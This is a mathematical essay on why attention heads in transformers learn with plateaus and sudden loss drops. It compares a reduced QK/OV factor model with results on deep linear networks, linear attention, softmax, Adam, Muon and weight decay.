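Only the middle term lowers the loss when the model resembles its target, and it is a product of two overlaps. Suppose all four matrices $P$, $R$, $P^*$ and $R^*$ have norm 1. The loss is 0 when $P$ and $R$ are both right. When $P$ is right but $R$ has no overlap with its target, the loss is 2, which is worse than the loss of 1 from setting every weight to zero. The QK and OV matrices therefore both have to be right. The model's authors call this loss artificial and chose it because it has this property.

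The loss isn't completely arbitrary. Without softmax, component $c$ of a head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \sum_{a,b,d} P_{ab}\,R_{cd}\;x_{i,a}\,x_{j,b}\,x_{j,d},$$

so the entries of $P \otimes R$ are the coefficients of a head with no softmax. The toy model compares these coefficients with the correct ones, instead of comparing the head's outputs.

But some very different heads are identical in the toy model. Flipping the signs of both $P$ and $R$ leaves $P \otimes R$ unchanged. In a real head, flipping the sign of the QK matrix makes the head attend most to the tokens it previously attended to least, and no change to the OV matrix can undo this. Doubling $P$ and halving $R$ also leaves $P \otimes R$ unchanged, but it would concentrate a real head's attention on fewer tokens.

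### The loss of part of a network

People replying online to the four-matrix proposal raised the more basic question of how to model a sub-circuit inside a network, since a sub-circuit has no loss function of its own. A language model's loss compares its predictions with the next token, and no training example specifies what a QK matrix should be. One suggestion was to treat the entries of the matrix as scores, apply softmax to them and use the cross-entropy loss. This makes little sense for a QK matrix, but it makes some sense for an OV matrix combined with the embedding and output matrices, because its entries are then contributions to token scores.

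Gradient descent updates a head using the gradient of the whole network's loss, so at any moment the head's loss is $L(M)$ with all the other weights held at their current values. This function changes as training updates the other weights, but the reduced model requires a fixed loss function.

Two replacements stay fixed because they compare a network with its own trained version. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) defines a "behavioral loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original. This loss is zero at the trained weights by definition, so the gradient term in its Taylor expansion vanishes even if training stopped early. Nagel and colleagues use the squared error in a single layer's output, which they consider the best choice available without knowledge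 of the later layers.

Both are reasonable measures of how much a change damages a trained network, but the network did not minimise either one during training, because both depend on the finished network, which did not yet exist. The reduced model has the same problem, since its loss contains $M^*$ from the first step. Its description of learning is therefore only as accurate as the assumption that training pushes a real head towards roughly the same matrix throughout.

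The table lists the simplifications that separate the reduced model from a head in a transformer.

| Simplification | Reduced model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen surroundings | All other weights have their final values throughout | All weights change together |
| Equal curvature | Errors of the same size in $M$ cost the same in every direction | Some directions matter a great deal and others not at all |
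| Squared loss | Squared distance from $M^*$, however far away $M$ is | Cross-entropy on the next token |
| No softmax | The loss depends on the entries of the QK matrix directly | Softmax turns scores into attention weights |
| Plain gradient flow | Infinitely small steps along the exact gradient | Finite steps on random batches, usually with Adam |
| Size of the starting weights | Small, so that $M$ starts near zero | Set by the initialisation, and not always small |
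| Low-rank target | $M^*$ has a few nonzero singular values | The rank can be as high as the head width |
| One circuit at a time | One QK or OV matrix, or one of each in the four-matrix model | Many heads and MLPs, which can share or duplicate work |

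## Solving the reduced model: why the loss waits and then falls

The smallest version of the reduced model has a single number in each factor. The target is a number $s$, the model multiplies two learned numbers $u$ and $v$, and the loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(s - uv)^2$. Under gradient flow,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = (s - uv)\,v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = (s - uv)\,u.$$

While $u$ and $v$ are both close to zero, neither changes much, even if their product is far from its target. The point $u = v = 0$ is a saddle. Near it, the loss is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 - s\,uv$, which falls if $u$ and $v$ grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs.

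### Two factors

If $u$ and $v$ start equal and positive, they stay equal, and their product $w = uv$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w), \qquad w(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/w_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}},$$

where $w_0$ is the starting value. This is the logistic curve, and Saxe and colleagues derived it as the exact solution for one component of a two-layer linear network. With $s = 1$ and $w_0 = 0.0001$, the product reaches half the target at about time 4.6. The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes only about 2.2. The loss starts at 0.5, has fallen by about 1% at time 2 and by 8% at time 3, and is below 0.002 by time 6.

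By contrast, training a single number $m$ on the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - m)^2$ produces no plateau, however close to zero $m$ starts. Starting from zero, $m$ follows $m = s(1 - e^{-t})$, which rises fastest at the beginning and reaches half the target at time 0.69.

A product can also avoid the plateau if only one of its factors starts small. Gradient flow never changes the difference $u^2 - v^2$, so if $u$ starts at 1 and $v$ at 0, then $u^2 + v^2$ is always at least 1. The product therefore grows at the rate $(s - w)(u^2 + v^2)$, which is substantial from the start.

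The wait also depends on the signs of the starting values. If $u$ starts at 0.01 and $v$ at −0.009, one of them must first change sign, and the product reaches half the target at time 7.6 or so instead of 4.6. If $u$ and $v$ start as exact opposites, they shrink towards the saddle and never escape it, but a random start has zero probability of producing exact opposites.

### Three or more factors

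With three equal factors of size $a$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - a^3)^2$, each factor obeys $da/dt = (s - a^3)\,a^2$. While $a$ is small this is nearly $da/dt = s a^2$, which gives

$$\frac{1}{a(t)} \approx \frac{1}{a(0)} - st.$$

For $s = 1$ and $a(0) = 0.01$, the right-hand side falls from 100 to zero by time 100, so $a$ must become large shortly before then. In the full equation, $a$ reaches the halfway point at about time 99, compared with 4.6 for two factors of the same size. The rise from 10% to 90% takes only about 2 time units, so the drop looks far more sudden relative to the wait.

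Part of the difference comes from the starting product, which is 0.000001 with three factors and 0.0001 with two. Starting each of the three factors at 0.046 makes the products equal and shortens the wait to about 21. The rest comes from the wait being more sensitive to starting size with three factors. Reducing every factor from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the wait from 4.6 to 6.9 with two factors, and from 99 to 999 with three.

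*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule for how long a product of $L$ matrices, all starting at a small scale $\alpha$, takes to leave the saddle at zero. The time is of order $\log(1/\alpha)$ for two matrices and $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for three or more. With three or more, the second derivatives of the loss vanish at zero along with the first, so the surface around the saddle is much flatter.

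The same rule holds for some nonlinear networks if one counts only the layers that start small, as Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*. With one small layer, the wait doesn't depend on the starting size $\alpha$. With two, it grows logarithmically as $\alpha$ shrinks, and with $r \geq 3$ it grows as $\alpha^{-(r-2)}$. Adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constants. The proof doesn't cover attention. It applies to fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity and one output, trained by gradient flow on a squared loss, and it requires the target to have some linear correlation with the inputs.

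### Two vectors

When the factors are vectors, the model also has to find the right directions. Let the target be $a b^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and $d$ entries each, and let the model be $x y^\top$. The equations become

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (b \cdot y)\,a - \|y\|^2 x, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = (a \cdot x)\,b - \|x\|^2 y.$$

The first term in the equation for $x$ adds to $x$ along the correct direction $a$, in proportion to how much of $y$ already lies along $b$. The second term in each equation shrinks the whole vector. The part of $x$ perpendicular to $a$ can therefore only shrink, while the part of $x$ along $a$ and the part of $y$ along $b$ reinforce each other.

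At the start, the wrong parts dominate, because a random vector in 100 dimensions has on average a hundredth of its squared length along any given direction. The paper that proposed the four-matrix model solves this case approximately, keeping only the largest terms at each stage. In this solution, the wrong parts first decay exponentially, which lowers the loss. The loss then hardly changes while the correct parts grow but are still small. Finally, the loss drops steeply, and growth levels off as the product nears the target.

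For one convenient start, no approximation is necessary. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both have length $r$ and correct parts of $r/\sqrt{d}$, the typical size for random vectors, with the same sign. The product of the correct parts is then exactly

$$(a \cdot x)(b \cdot y) = \frac{e^{2t}}{e^{2t} + 2(d-1)t - 1 + d/r^2}.$$

For $d = 100$ and $r = 1$ (starting vectors as long as the target vectors), the loss changes as follows.

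| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The loss first falls because the wrong parts decay, which takes the model from a bad guess towards no guess at all (a loss of 0.5). Training therefore moves towards the saddle at zero before moving away from it. The loss flattens only briefly between the two falls here, because a correct part of one tenth is not very small. The wrong parts decay more slowly than an exponential because the rate at which $x$ shrinks depends on the length of $y$, which is also shrinking.

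With $r = 0.01$ the initial fall disappears, because the wrong parts are too small to affect the loss. The vectors still turn towards the target during the plateau. The ratio of the wrong part's squared length to the correct part's is $(d-1)e^{-2t}$, which does not depend on $r$. At time 4.6, the correct part makes up about 99% of each vector's squared length, but the loss has fallen by only 2%. The product reaches half the target at time 6.9.

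Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, prove that the same separation occurs when the target has many directions to learn. As the starting weights get smaller, the directions take about the same time to align, but the time before the loss falls grows as the logarithm of one over the starting scale. Their proof uses a special starting point, in which one factor is zero and the other has randomly oriented, perpendicular columns of equal length. If an attention head learned this way, the alignment of its QK matrix with the final matrix would be a progress measure, rising well before the loss fell.

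### Larger singular values first

For a target with several singular values, Saxe and colleagues' solution gives the time at which the model learns each one. If the factors start out lined up with the target and balanced in size, each singular value $s_i$ follows the two-factor solution exactly, with the halfway point at

$$t_i = \frac{1}{2 s_i}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s_i}{w_0} - 1\right).$$

The two-by-two matrix $M$ used earlier to explain rank has singular values 3 and 1. If both components start at 0.0001, the first reaches half its final value at time 1.7 and the second at 4.6. The loss starts at 5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops again. With a head of width one, the loss would stop at 0.5 because the best matrix the head can represent is the rank-1 approximation $M_1$, so the wider model's second plateau is at the narrower model's final loss.

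Saxe and colleagues also simulated linear networks that started from small random weights. These weights don't satisfy the alignment assumption, but the networks still followed the formula closely. Networks with a tanh nonlinearity showed similar plateaus and transitions, though no one had proved that they would.

Separate drops require a large enough gap between the singular values. Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, count two components as learned one after the other if the larger is nearly finished before the smaller has moved much. The examples here set those cutoffs at 90% and 10%, and the smaller singular value at 1. With two factors and a larger singular value of 3, the products must start below about 0.007, which is easy to arrange. If the larger singular value is only 1.1, they must start below about $4 \times 10^{-21}$. With three factors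 and a larger singular value of 1.1, Gissin and colleagues' bounds put the threshold between $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-4}$.

A QK matrix may have dozens of singular values of similar size, so a real loss curve without separate drops would be only weak evidence against the reduced model.

### Greedy low-rank learning

These formulas depend on a squared distance to a fixed target. Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, study a much wider class, in which the loss is any smooth convex function $f$ of a matrix $W = UU^\top$. They show that gradient flow from a tiny start behaves like an algorithm they call greedy low-rank learning:

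1. Start with $W = 0$.
2. Find the direction in which adding a small rank-1 matrix lowers the loss fastest, which is the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f(W)$.
3. Add a small component in that direction, which allows the rank to rise by one, and run gradient descent until it stops.
4. If the result isn't a minimum of $f$ over all allowed matrices, return to step 2.

Li and colleagues prove the first round under mild conditions, mainly that the top eigenvalue is unique and that the starting point has some overlap with its eigenvector. They say the later rounds happen "generically", because gradient flow might approach a saddle from an unusual direction that lacks the next component. Similarly, for deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues prove the path from the first saddle to the second and conjecture the rest. They support the conjecture with experiments, including one in which a four-layer network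 passed through three plateaus as it fitted a rank-3 matrix.

In the greedy picture, the first direction learned is the top singular direction of $-\nabla f(0)$. In the reduced model, $-\nabla f(0)$ is the target itself, so this is also the target's top singular direction. The two can differ if the loss weights some errors more heavily than others. A head could then learn a direction early because the loss is steep along it, even though that direction ends up with a small singular value in the trained QK matrix. The order of learning therefore may not match the order of the final singular values.

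A preference for low rank can also conflict with a preference for small weights. Li and colleagues construct a problem where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a four-by-four matrix. A rank-2 solution has squared weights that sum to 400, but gradient flow starting from tiny weights finds a rank-1 solution whose squared weights sum to 20,002.

This applies only when training starts near the saddle. For a deep linear network with hidden layers of width $n$, Jacot and colleagues compare the starting variance of the weights with $1/n$. If the variance shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the network widens, training starts closer to a saddle and the plateaus lengthen. If it shrinks more slowly, training starts close to a solution and the plateaus disappear. Noise from random batches seems to matter less. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer,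 Semler and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this noise doesn't fundamentally alter the saddle-to-saddle pattern, though the paper's exact equations again require aligned and balanced weights.

### Experiments at rank 1, 10 and 100

The paper that proposed the four-matrix model also reports numerical runs of the two-matrix version, with 100-dimensional vectors and a model of the same rank as its target. At rank 1 the loss fell, levelled off and fell again, as the vector equations predict. At rank 10 the pattern was similar but the plateau was longer. At rank 100, which is full rank for matrices of this size, there was no plateau, and the initial exponential fall turned directly into a slow power law.

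They conclude that low rank lengthens the wait because, with fewer learned vectors, one is less likely to start near a given target vector. At full rank, the starting vectors together span every direction, so each part of the target produces a useful gradient from the beginning.

For small starting weights, one can estimate how much this matters. If the factors have $k$ columns with random entries of typical size $\varepsilon$, each singular direction of the target begins with a growing component of about $k\varepsilon^2/2$, and the wait is roughly

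$$\frac{1}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{2s}{k\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

For $s = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this gives about 5.0 with one column and 2.6 with a hundred. The effect is only logarithmic, and it would not remove the plateau by itself unless the starting weights were fairly large.

The proposers mention another cause, which may well matter more at rank 100. A large random target has singular values of many sizes, including some close to zero, and the model learns each at its own time, which gives the loss curve its long tail. Martin and colleagues find the same thing in their exact treatment. With a finite number of directions the model moves from saddle to saddle, but as the number approaches infinity the separate steps become a continuous process.

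The experiments changed the rank of the target and the width of the model together, so they can't separate these explanations. They also don't quite support the general claim that the plateau gets longer as the rank falls, since it was longer at rank 10 than at rank 1. A better test would keep the target at rank 1 and widen only the model. If the estimate above is right, the plateau should then shorten slowly, with the logarithm of the width.

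At ranks above 1, some learned vectors moved towards one target vector and then partly away from it, producing a bump in the plots. The proposers guess that two learned vectors sometimes head for the same target until one turns towards a different target. They call their evidence for this weak, and a reader warned that the number of bumps could vary a lot between random starts. The plots show individual runs, so the plateau lengths might also vary between starts.

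### Four matrices

In the four-matrix model, the signal that moves the QK matrix $P$ towards its target is proportional to $\langle R, R^* \rangle$, the overlap between the OV matrix $R$ and its own target. Likewise, the signal that moves $R$ is proportional to the overlap between $P$ and its target. Two unrelated 100-by-100 matrices of norm 1 typically have an overlap of about 0.01, so the QK matrix starts with about a hundredth of the signal it would get if the OV matrix were already correct.

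The overlap can also be negative, in which case the signal pushes $P$ towards $-P^*$. The toy model can still reach a correct solution this way, because $-P^*$ and $-R^*$ together also count as one. But the two matrices must settle on the same sign before either can make much progress. The proposers did not solve these equations, but they argued that the loss should stay flat until the matrices reach a region where the signals agree, and then drop suddenly. The loss followed this pattern in a run at rank 2.

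Replacing every matrix with a single number gives a solvable version of the model. With a target of 1 and four factors that each start at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the product reaches half its target at about time 5,000, compared with 4.6 for two factors. The reduced model freezes the OV matrix at its trained value, which turns the four-factor problem into the two-factor one. The predicted wait is therefore much shorter, and it grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ rather than as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

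One could test this difference in a small transformer by shrinking only the initial query and key weights in one set of runs, shrinking all four of a head's matrices in another, and measuring how the plateau lengthens. If the analogy holds, the plateau should lengthen logarithmically in the first set and as a power law in the second as the initial weights get smaller.

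## Putting back what the reduced model leaves out

Researchers have restored many of the reduced model's missing parts, usually one or two at a time. Linear attention, an attention head without the softmax, is the best place to start because its link to linear networks is exact. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, worked out how linear attention learns one task from the start of training to the end.

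### Linear attention as a linear network

In-context learning means solving a new problem from examples in the input, without changing any weights. Here the problem is linear regression. Each input contains $N$ pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ and a query $x_q$. The $x$'s are random vectors with $D$ entries, and every $y_n$ equals $w \cdot x_n$ for some hidden vector $w$. The model has to output $w \cdot x_q$. Each input has its own random $w$, so memorising answers doesn't help.

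Some of a head's weights are unnecessary for this task, and if they start at zero they stay there. The output of $H$ heads is then

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{H} v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\, x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n,$$

where $U_i$ is a block of head $i$'s QK matrix and $v_i$ is a single number from its OV matrix. The data enter only as products of an entry of $\beta$ and an entry of $x_q$. Zhang and colleagues call the list of these products a cubic feature, because each one multiplies three numbers from the input. The output is linear in the cubic feature, and the coefficients are products of $v_i$ and the entries of $U_i$, summed over heads. This is exactly a two-layer linear network. Since the two models compute the same function of the same weights, they also learn in the same way, whatever the optimiser.

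This derivation needs no Taylor expansion, and it allows the QK and OV weights to train together instead of freezing one of them. It also avoids the important assumption of equal curvature.

### One drop or several

Theorists often merge a head's query and key weights and train the resulting QK matrix directly, as in 20 papers that Zhang and colleagues cite. Their merged model has only two fixed points (places where the gradient is zero) if weight settings that compute the same function are counted as one. These are a saddle at zero and the best solution. When the starting weights are small, the loss stays nearly flat, drops once and then levels off. The early gradient pushes every head's merged matrix $U_i$ towards the same matrix $\Lambda^2$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The eigenvectors of $\Lambda$ are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues are the variances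 of the inputs along them. A merged matrix can grow along all of these directions at once.

With separate query and key weights of rank one, $U_i = k_i q_i^\top$, and each head can hold only one direction. The model now has $2^D$ fixed points, one for each subset of eigenvectors it could have learned. The main experiment used $D = 4$, which gives 16 fixed points, with $N = 31$ and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Starting from small weights, training visited only five of these points, adding the eigenvectors in order from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In a very long context, the loss on each plateau is the sum of the eigenvalues not yet learned. With only 31 examples, the model can't infer $w$ as precisely, so the formula for the loss gives somewhat higher values, which closely matched the simulations.

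| Eigenvectors learned | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, very long context | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Loss, 31 examples | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

The merged and separate models finish with the same solution, so nobody could tell them apart by their final predictions.

Zhang and colleagues proved where the fixed points are, but they inferred the path between them partly from simulations. In their approximation, one head grows during each drop while the others stay almost still. The growing head's value, key and query weights all have the same size $v$, which obeys

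$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2 - c\,\lambda^3 v^5,$$

where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, $\tau$ sets the unit of time and $c$ is close to 1 in long contexts. Apart from the units, this is the equation for three equal factors from the previous section. The wait is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$, so a head takes 16 times as long to learn the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.1 as the one with 0.4. It also grows in proportion to one over the starting size. In the merged model, which has two factors, it grows only logarithmically. Merging the query and key weights therefore changes both the number of drops and how the plateaus depend on the starting weights.

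The same equation implies that, in long contexts, a head's QK matrix ends with a singular value of $\lambda^{-2/3}$ in each direction, which is about 1.8 for the direction learned first and 4.6 for the direction learned last. Taking $M^*$ from the trained heads and assuming equal curvature would therefore predict the reverse of the actual learning order. As in greedy low-rank learning, the gradient at zero gives the correct order, and here that gradient is proportional to $\Lambda^2$.

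Real heads have a rank well above one. In a head of rank $R$, $R$ pairs of key and query vectors share a single value weight. The first pair can't learn quickly until the value weight has grown, but the others then get a strong gradient and learn quickly. In an experiment with $D = 8$, heads of rank 1 produced eight clear plateaus. Heads of rank 2 produced clear plateaus after 0, 2, 4 and 6 eigenvectors, and heads of rank 4 only after 0 and 4. Clear plateaus occur when the number of learned eigenvectors is a multiple of $R$ (the paper's wording, that it "divides" $R$, doesn't fit these examples). With a rank of around 100, as in many language models, this model would predict a clear plateau for each new head, not for each direction within a head.

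Bai and Huang (2026), in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, simplify the same task further. They merge the query and key weights and hold the value weights fixed, which leaves a single trained factor. The learning equation is then linear, and they can solve it exactly for any finite training set. But without a product of small factors there is no saddle, and every component approaches its final value exponentially. Training on the same regression task can therefore show no plateau, one plateau, or one for each eigenvector, depending only on which of the head's weights are trained separately.

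The form of the output matters too. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (Mainali and Teixeira, 2025) also merges the query and key weights, but its $y$ is a vector, so the OV part is a full matrix. Each eigenvector then has its own pair of factors, which follows the logistic curve, and the loss can fall in several steps despite the merging. The exact solution requires the weights to start with the same eigenvectors as the input covariance. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a similar starting condition but keeps the query and key matrices separate. Both solutions describe how fast each direction grows, but not how a head learns that direction.

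### Softmax

Zhang and colleagues repeated both experiments with softmax added and everything else unchanged. The merged model's loss again had one abrupt drop, and the separate model's had several, with stretches of much slower learning between them. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task with four-dimensional inputs, and the theory doesn't cover the softmax case.

*Context Collapse* (2026) defends linear attention more broadly. Like full transformers, linear attention models train better with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which follows the gradient on random batches), have gradient noise with occasional very large values, and have a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others. These similarities make linear attention a reasonable model for comparing optimisers, but we can infer little about plateaus from them, because a model could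 have all three properties without passing near a saddle.

Adding softmax changes what a head does when its QK matrix is zero. In linear attention, the head then outputs nothing, so the OV matrix gets no gradient. With softmax, equal scores become equal attention weights, and the head outputs an average over the context. If this average helps predict the next token, the OV matrix can start learning immediately, but the QK matrix still can't start until the OV matrix has. In the regression task, the average is uncorrelated with the answer, which may be why adding softmax made so little difference there.

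*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* solves a case in which the average does help. Each sequence mixes tokens that reveal its class with common tokens that reveal nothing, and the class determines the next token. Both matrices are merged and start at zero. Let $o$ be the size of the OV matrix, $k$ the size of the QK matrix and $\alpha$ the share of attention on the informative tokens. Under gradient flow on the cross-entropy loss,

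$$\frac{do}{dt} \propto \frac{\alpha}{e^{\alpha o} + M - 1}, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} \propto \frac{\alpha(1 - \alpha)\,o}{e^{\alpha o} + M - 1},$$

where $M$ is the number of classes. At the start, $\alpha$ is simply the informative tokens' share of the context, so $o$ grows from the first step. The rate for $k$ is proportional to $o$ and therefore starts at zero. In the four-matrix model, the QK and OV matrices each have to wait for the other. In this case only the QK matrix has to wait, and since the gradient at the start isn't zero, training doesn't begin at a saddle.

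Softmax also affects the end of training. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a value matrix multiplied by a softmax vector. It finds that, under both squared and logistic loss, gradient flow favours solutions that put almost all the weight on a few positions. The reduced model lacks this sharpening. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) finds that when a task requires very concentrated attention, the loss falls roughly as the −1/3 power of training time, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as long. The reduced model approaches its target exponentially, so it would badly underestimate this time.

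### Lazy and rich regimes

Most of these results assume small starting weights, which put training in the rich regime. The weights turn towards the directions the task requires, and the loss curve is S-shaped. With large enough starting weights, training enters the lazy regime instead. Small relative changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data, the network behaves almost like a linear function of those changes, and the loss falls exponentially.

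Zhang and colleagues varied the starting scale from 0.000001 to 0.1 in the merged model and from 0.02 to 0.8 in the separate one. Larger starting weights shortened every plateau, and at the largest scales both models had exponential curves. The narrower range for the separate model makes sense if its plateaus come from three small factors. Going from 0.8 to 0.02 should then lengthen the plateaus about 40-fold, whereas going from 0.1 to 0.000001 in the merged model should lengthen them only about sixfold.

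Practical starting weights often fall between the two regimes. At intermediate scales, Zhang and colleagues found curves that looked like a mixture of an exponential and an S-curve, and they note that language models' loss curves often look similar when induction heads form. A theory that assumes very small starting weights could therefore correctly explain why a language model's loss drops but overestimate how long the plateau before the drop lasts.

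Theorists have had more success with softmax in the lazy regime. *Finite-Time Analysis of Gradient Descent for Shallow Transformers* (2026) keeps the softmax and several heads, but assumes that the weights stay close to their starting values during training. Such an analysis can show that training succeeds, but it can't explain a plateau that arises because a head's weights have to grow from near zero.

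### Adam and Muon

Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. Near a saddle all the gradients are small, so this division speeds up learning most where gradient flow is slowest. In an idealised version of Adam, every weight moves at speed 1 in the direction that lowers the loss. If $L$ equal factors start at size $a_0$, each has size $a_0 + t$ at time $t$ until their product reaches its target. With a target of 1, the product reaches half its target at $t = 2^{-1/L} - a_0$.

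| Factors and starting size | Gradient flow | Idealised Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| Two factors, 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.71 |
| Three factors, 0.01 | 99 | 0.78 |
| Three factors, 0.001 | 999 | 0.79 |

Although the two columns don't use comparable units of time, we can compare how the times depend on starting size. That dependence almost disappears under idealised Adam. A researcher who shrinks the starting weights to count the small factors in a circuit should use plain gradient descent, because Adam could hide the dependence even if the toy model is right.

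Adam also escapes saddles faster in experiments with real optimisers. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (2026), gradient descent with a small step size took much longer than Adam to leave a starting point near a saddle, and the gap widened with depth. In the same paper's fine-tuning experiments on vision models, the loss had fewer and weaker downward-curving directions under Adam than under SGD, which suggests that Adam had moved further from the saddles.

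The researchers who proposed the four-matrix model also tried Adam on their two-matrix version in informal runs. Most of the behaviour stayed the same, but a plateau appeared in every run at rank 100, where gradient descent had produced none. They suggest that Adam makes different vectors learn at more similar rates. This would fit the explanation that a full-rank target has no plateau under gradient descent because its many components finish at different times. If Adam makes them finish together, the separate drops should merge into one. Nobody seems to have tested this. A reader who ran AdamW (Adam with a separate form of weight decay) at rank 1 found only that it sped everything up.

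Muon changes the dynamics more because it evens out the singular values of each update, so every direction in the update moves at the same speed. *To Use or not to Use Muon* solves a simplified version of Muon on linear attention with as many heads as eigenvectors. Each head's weights grow linearly, and the time to learn an eigenvector is proportional to $\lambda^{-1/3}$. For eigenvalues of 0.4 and 0.1, the slower head takes about 1.6 times as long as the faster, compared with 16 times under gradient flow. The proof requires small starting weights that already line up with the eigenvectors.

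The same paper compares full Muon with SGD in a two-layer transformer with softmax. The model had to continue sequences that step around a cycle of eight numbers. It trained on steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but never −2. The SGD model did nearly as well on the unseen step as on the step of 2, and one of its heads contributed more than the other. The Muon model used its heads more equally and did poorly on the unseen step. Developers have used Muon to train large models, including DeepSeek-V4, so heads in some current language models may not learn one after another even if the rest of the theory is right.

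### Cross-entropy and weight decay

The slow start of a product of two matrices doesn't depend on the squared loss. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* shows this for the OV matrix under cross-entropy, assuming that its two factors start out balanced in size. The product then follows the same gradient as a single merged matrix would, but with a multiplier that grows in proportion to the product's size, so it learns slowly while it is small.

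The end of training can be quite different. If the next token is always certain, cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, so there is no finite $M^*$ to approach. In the solved example with informative and common tokens, the OV matrix grows roughly as $\ln t$ and the QK matrix as $(\ln t)^2$ until attention saturates. In natural text, the next token is usually uncertain, so the best scores are finite.

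One of the people who proposed the four-matrix model also tried the two-matrix version with cross-entropy, after a reader suggested treating the matrix entries as scores. At rank 2 the loss had two plateaus, and at full rank the behaviour was the same as before. At rank 10 training had trouble reaching the best solution. These runs were also informal, but they are some evidence that low-rank plateaus persist with cross-entropy.

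Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at a rate proportional to its size, and its effect on the reduced model is easy to calculate. If the decay rate is $\gamma$ and the two factors are equal, the product $w$ of a component with singular value $s$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,(s - \gamma - w).$$

This is the logistic equation from before, with $s$ replaced by $s - \gamma$. In the earlier example with singular values 3 and 1, setting $\gamma = 0.5$ lowers both final values and delays the halfway times from 1.7 and 4.6 to 2.0 and 8.5. The plateau between the drops becomes much longer, and if $\gamma$ is 1 or more, the model never learns the smaller component. Weight decay alone can therefore lower the rank of a QK matrix.

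AdamW applies weight decay separately from the rescaled gradient, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. In the idealised version of Adam, a factor close to zero still moves at nearly full speed, because the decay on a tiny weight is tiny. A small component can therefore grow even when ordinary weight decay would have suppressed it.

In Bai and Huang's exact solution, weight decay has another role. When there are fewer training examples than weights, the training error is flat in some directions, so without weight decay the weights keep their starting values along those directions. Weight decay shrinks these values exponentially at the rate $\gamma$, which can lower the test error long after the model has fitted its training examples.

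### Surroundings that keep moving

The reduced model sets every other weight to its final value from the beginning. In *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*, a one-layer transformer starts with all its weights at a small size $\varepsilon$. The largest term in its loss that depends on the weights involves the value and MLP weights but not the query and key weights, so the value and MLP weights grow first, using the average over the context. Once they have almost stopped changing, the query and key weights follow

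$$\frac{dW_Q}{dt} = F\,W_K, \qquad \frac{dW_K}{dt} = F^\top W_Q,$$

where the matrix $F$ depends on the data and on the value and MLP weights at that time. These are the equations of the reduced model near zero, with $F$ in place of $M^*$. If $F$ has a unique largest singular value, the query and key matrices both approach rank 1.

The reduced model therefore describes this stage of learning fairly well, provided that time is measured from when the other weights settle and $F$ is used as the target. The proof covers only a two-class problem and assumes that the value and MLP weights settle. In experiments with AdamW and cross-entropy, the order was the same. The loss first fell quickly while the query and key weights hardly changed, then plateaued while the effective rank of those weights (a count of directions weighted by singular value) fell sharply. A two-layer transformer without layer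 normalisation went through the same stages when trained on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

The value and MLP weights don't stay settled, however. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) follows a one-layer transformer with softmax and cross-entropy as it trains on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. First, the embedding and output weights learn how common each token is. The model is then near a saddle, which it can leave only if the query and key weights grow. Their growth directs attention towards the most common token, but it also changes the embeddings, which weakens that attention. Small differences between the rarer tokens then let the embeddings grow in a new direction, and the cycle begins again.

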